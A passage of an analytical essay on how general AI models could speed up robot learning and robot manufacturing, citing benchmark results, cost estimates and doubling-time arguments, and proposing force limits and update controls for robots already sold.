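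The robotics company XDOF later ran more systematic tests with Ember-0, a benchmark of 16 two-armed tasks with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had done neither on this benchmark, despite 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. With 480 attempts, the overall gain is far too large to be luck. It came with a new release of a general model, so a larger robot fleet isn't needed to explain it.

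GPT-6 Astra's weaknesses are precision, speed and cost. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, and a four-legged robot it controlled directly walked for just five seconds (机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026)). In a test by the data company Toloka, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software, but each episode cost about $5 (Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). At 100 episodes a day, that would be over $180,000 a year per robot.

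A general model could still make the fleet's loop much cheaper to start. Suppose each attempt costs $5 in model fees and 41% of attempts succeed. A successful recording then costs about $12, and the training cluster can use many of them to train a small VLA that runs onboard. After that, the fleet's own practice could supply the training data. Berman and colleagues suggest that general models may already be useful as a source of robot training data. These models could also judge whether episodes succeeded, which is one of the tasks that still needs people.

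Michael's other route has early examples too. 机器之心 reports that one researcher gave GPT-6 Astra camera images and movements from real demonstrations, and the model built a simulated copy of the scene, including estimates of physical properties. That could reduce the work of making simulators, though a convincing copy of one scene doesn't show that policies trained in it will work on real robots.

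Michael treats the whole argument as a possibility. Robots may need more physical data than a frontier model can infer, or ordinary VLA training may succeed first. The results since September make the first route look much more plausible than it did in August, but these results are still far from the reliability that most paying jobs require, so they don't make fleet experience redundant.

### Robots that build robots

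Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, make a separate argument for very fast growth that doesn't depend on a fleet learning from its work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, they consider what would happen if robots could do all the physical work of making more robots. They expect AI to make human workers more productive first, perhaps increasing physical output tenfold. Fully autonomous factories would come next, and possibly microscopic machines much later.

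They estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double at the start:

- **From factories.** US manufacturing adds value each year worth about half of its physical capital. If all that value went into new capital, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.
- **From humanoids.** A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do $240,000 worth of work. If it cost $100,000, it would earn its own cost in five months. Having to build new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human planning and management bring it back to about one.

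The paper's main text gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the paper says the latest doubling in the number of robots took six years. The stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, and at that rate it would double in about eight years.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. By comparing other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each, so the number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years. If the first three doublings took two years each, the same growth would take ten and a half years.

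This loop accelerates more easily than a fleet that only learns. A fleet of robots that build robots grows exponentially even if the technology never improves, so any fall in the robots' cost raises the growth rate. A fleet whose robots do other work accelerates only if *a* × *b* is above 1.

Faster fleet learning would mainly affect when this process could begin. The estimates assume AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. If fleets reached that point five years sooner, robot factories could start five years sooner. The first doubling would still take about as long, because learning would not make concrete set faster or supply the machines a new factory needs.

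The loop could affect the result in smaller ways. If the robots worked only as fast as an average person, they would take ten months to earn back their cost instead of five. Robots in a robot factory could also learn to waste less material or assemble parts faster, which would lower the cost of the next robots. But a fleet that got very good at folding laundry would do almost nothing to lower that cost.

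### Reasons to expect fast or slow progress

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, is among those who expect rapid progress. According to 徐 (2026), in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, he predicts that robots may tidy rooms on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that a future GPT-7 might solve embodied AI outright. He bases this on a GPT model that controlled a Unitree robot without extra training, even changing paint and washing brushes. Unitree sells robot bodies, so it would benefit if another company supplied a cheap and capable policy.

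Davidson and Hadshar also expect very fast growth eventually, but for economic reasons and only after AI has automated much cognitive work. They think physical automation will start later and move more slowly at first, because robot data is expensive and factories take time to build.

Paxton expects slower progress. He thinks the growing number of robots will eventually provide enough varied data if companies can share and use it, but that "it might take a while". A harsher assessment of the economics, published in Fortune, was that humanoids are still expensive to make, fragile and dependent on carefully arranged surroundings. In 2025 many Chinese orders came from state-owned companies, and the government warned of a possible bubble.

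Some of this disagreement is about what counts as progress. A general model that can attempt hundreds of new tasks with a 40% success rate is a big scientific advance, but few businesses would use it. Recent evidence favours the optimists on how many tasks robots can attempt, but the sceptics have a better case on how soon robots will do them reliably and cheaply enough to pay for a much larger fleet.

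### New abilities for robots already sold

Unlike most products, a robot can gain abilities after someone buys it. By August 2026 Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids (Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026)), and AgiBot's total reached 20,000 in September (Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026)). Many of these robots could become more capable within days if a better policy fits their computers or they can reach it over a network.

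Building robots before a breakthrough would remove part of the delay that Davidson and Hadshar expect. They argue that it would take years to produce millions of humanoids after somebody developed a perfect one. If shipments roughly doubled each year, from 50,000 in 2026 to 750,000 in 2030, manufacturers would have delivered about 1.5 million by the end of 2030, so they would not have to build the first million after a breakthrough in 2031.

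The risk is limited for now. Many current humanoids are small and made for performances and research, and no software update can give a robot stronger hands or a missing sensor. Large AI models are also slow and expensive to run. Safety preparation should therefore focus on the robots that manufacturers will sell over the next few years, because they may still be in use when much better control policies arrive.

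A manufacturer can judge those robots by what their bodies could do under a better policy, as well as by what they do when sold. A humanoid that can lift 20 kg and move quickly around a kitchen can hurt someone even if its first policy only has it give guided tours. This is another reason to keep force and speed limits separate from the policy.

Staged release by the manufacturer isn't enough if other people can connect their own models to the robot. A Unitree robot got its painting skills from a model that Unitree had neither trained nor released. The control interface therefore needs protection too. A manufacturer could keep the limits active whichever model controls the robot, record which model each command came from, and require the owner's approval before a new model is connected.

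Developers of general models could test them on robots before release, even if they don't sell robots. The results would depend heavily on how the model controls the robot. Berman and colleagues found that models which mostly failed when controlling a robot's joints directly could complete real navigation tasks through a pretrained controller. A developer that tested only direct control could badly underestimate what customers could do with the model and a few extra tools.

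Regulators may also get less warning than they are used to. A new factory is easy to see and takes a year or more to build, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's score on Ember-0 in two months. Regulators would learn little from sales figures about a sudden change in what existing robots can do. They would learn more from an up-to-date count of robots by type and strength, a record of who can update them, and regular tests of the best available models on the most common robot bodies.

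Force limits and update records are useful for today's robots, so these measures are worth taking even if progress turns out to be slow. Adding them later will be much harder if progress is fast and a million robots are already in people's homes.
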